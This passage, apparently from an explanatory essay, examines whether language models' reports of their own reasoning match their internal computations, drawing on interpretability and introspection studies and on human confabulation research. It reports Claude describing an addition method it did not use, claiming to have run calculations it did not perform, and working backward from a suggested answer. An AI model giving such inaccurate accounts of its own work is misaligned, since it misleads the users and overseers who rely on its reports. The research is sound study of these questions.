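A separate program can also check the image before a user sees the answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used a program that measures how well a question fits an image. It cut the mirage rates of 14 multimodal models from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5%. Such a check can catch a missing image, but it can't determine whether a model traced a letter.

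### Adding 36 and 59

To check a model's report of how it did something, researchers have to compare the report with what the model computes. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5, a multimodal model working from text, added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two results to get 95.

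When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding in its activations. The same could easily happen with letters, because people often write that they pictured something.

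The carrying step appears to be false as an account of what the model had just computed. The explanation was still partly right, since both methods use the fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. The question is also slightly ambiguous, because someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want a way to check the sum, which the school method provides.

Claude more clearly fabricated a report on a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number. It sometimes said it had run a calculation, but Anthropic found no evidence of one in its activations. Anthropic's method captures only part of what a model computes, so it could have missed the calculation. When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from it to find steps that would lead there.

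*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces any explanation of its answer in a further computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Researchers have to examine the activations to check whether the explanation is accurate, because a model may use a fact without mentioning it, and more transcripts won't resolve that.

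### Reports that follow the activations

Some reports do depend on what is happening inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
- The model doesn't infer the state by reading its own output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, instead of just turning the state directly into words.

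The last condition is the hardest to establish, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. Stimulating the concept of love, like steering a model toward "above", may only make the model more likely to say the word. To avoid this problem, Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a multimodal model, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

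Even a correct detection can come with made-up details. When Lindsey injected "constellations", the model named the concept but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly in my processing". The experiment confirms that the model detected the concept, but not that it saw anything vivid. When Lindsey injected "ocean" on another trial, the model denied noticing anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

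Lindsey also inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations as well, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer apparently drew on those activations, so altering them could make the answer false.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made such reports easier to score in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They changed the activations at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model which position, if any, they had changed.

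| Model | Training | Changed position named correctly | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Text-trained | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text-trained | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Multimodal | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary concepts, because Zou and colleagues chose the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. Still, two of the models had no training on images, so this ability doesn't require such training.

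Zou and colleagues also identified some of the attention heads involved. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the position. Redirecting the second group to a different position usually changed the position the model reported. Critics argue that models in such experiments may only be detecting that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues reply that this still counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. Either way, noticing a change is a much more limited ability than describing how one rotated a letter.

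A model may also have information about its internal states without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a largely hidden signal in models carried up to 1.66 bits about which of nine concepts researchers had injected earlier in a conversation. Identifying the concept with certainty would take about 3.17 bits.

The closest evidence on whether reports of imagining are true comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Anthropic developed a way to find patterns in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say particular words later. When Claude silently chose a sport, the pattern for "soccer" appeared before it answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude reported rugby.

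Silent reasoning also depended on these patterns. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a "spider" pattern appeared before the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, Claude followed an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Patterns for "orange", "thinking" and "imagery" appeared, although the sentence contained none of those words.

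A report such as "I was thinking of an orange" can therefore be true and depend on the model's activations. But the "imagery" pattern doesn't show that Claude formed an image. Anthropic's method links each pattern to a word, so it can detect the topic of imagery but can't show whether anything in the model represents the roundness of an orange. None of these experiments tested whether a model represented a letter's layout when it reported picturing the letter.

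### People also fill in the details

People are also unreliable when they report on their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

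Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an earlier puzzle by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one like a pendulum. Maier gave a hint by casually setting a cord in motion, and people often solved the puzzle soon afterward without crediting the hint. One psychology professor recalled imagining monkeys swinging from trees. The professor may have had this image, but the account left out the hint that had probably prompted the solution.

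People also misreport what their mental images contain. In *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023) ran five studies with more than 1,800 people. In one scene, participants imagined a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches* reports that the researchers asked about nine details, such as the size of the ball and the person's hair color. When people had the option to say that a detail was not part of their image, 78% chose it for at least two of the nine. When the researchers only asked for descriptions, people described all nine details.

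Some people may have added the details to their image when asked, in which case their answers accurately described a new image. Others may have made the details up. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that people readily confabulate when they can't leave a detail open. Spatial details such as the shape of the table were usually present, while hair color often wasn't.

Researchers could give models the same choice by asking one that claims to have pictured an R whether the leg was straight, where it began and how thick it was, and allowing "I hadn't decided" as an answer to each. If the model gave definite answers only when that option was missing, its original picture probably didn't include those details. But choosing that option wouldn't prove the model had pictured anything, because a model can learn from text that mental images are incomplete.

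### When the working is on the page

Reasoning tokens are a special case because they can form part of the process they describe. A person's account of an imagined rotation comes after the rotation, but a model can write down coordinates and then use them. Suppose it has to turn a capital L a quarter turn to the right and say where the short arm points:

```
I picture the letter L.
top of the stem    (0,4)  ->  (4,0)
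end of the foot    (2,0)  ->  (0,-2)
The foot now points down.
```

The opening sentence may be false even if the model's answer comes entirely from the coordinates. If the model later reports that it calculated where the two ends went, that report may be true, and the model could have learned this by rereading its own text. The user can check such a report, though it doesn't meet Lindsey's conditions for introspection.

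To find out whether the coordinates affect the answer, a tester can change (0,-2) to (0,2), remove the last line and let the model continue. If it answers that the foot points up, its answer followed the altered step. If it still answers "down", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the coordinates or corrected the mistake by redoing the rotation.

A better test changes something that the question left open. The question doesn't specify the length of the foot, so the model can't recover the original length by solving the problem again. The tester can change the length from 2 to 6 everywhere in the working and ask how far apart the two ends are. The distance should rise from about 4.5 to about 7.2. Similarly, AM-Bench's edits to the coordinates in drawing code affected whether models continued a picture.

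The tester should repeat the test with several letters and lengths, and include harmless edits, such as different spacing, to check that not just any edit changes the answer. The tester can also delete "I picture the letter L". If the answer stays the same without that sentence but changes when the coordinates change, the model relied on the coordinates and not on the sentence.

Deleting "I picture the letter" could change the answer even if the sentence is false, because the sentence might prompt the model to write out positions, just as "Let's work this out" might. To confirm the sentence, researchers would have to find a layout of the L in the activations before the model writes any coordinates, and show that changing that layout changes both the answer and the report.
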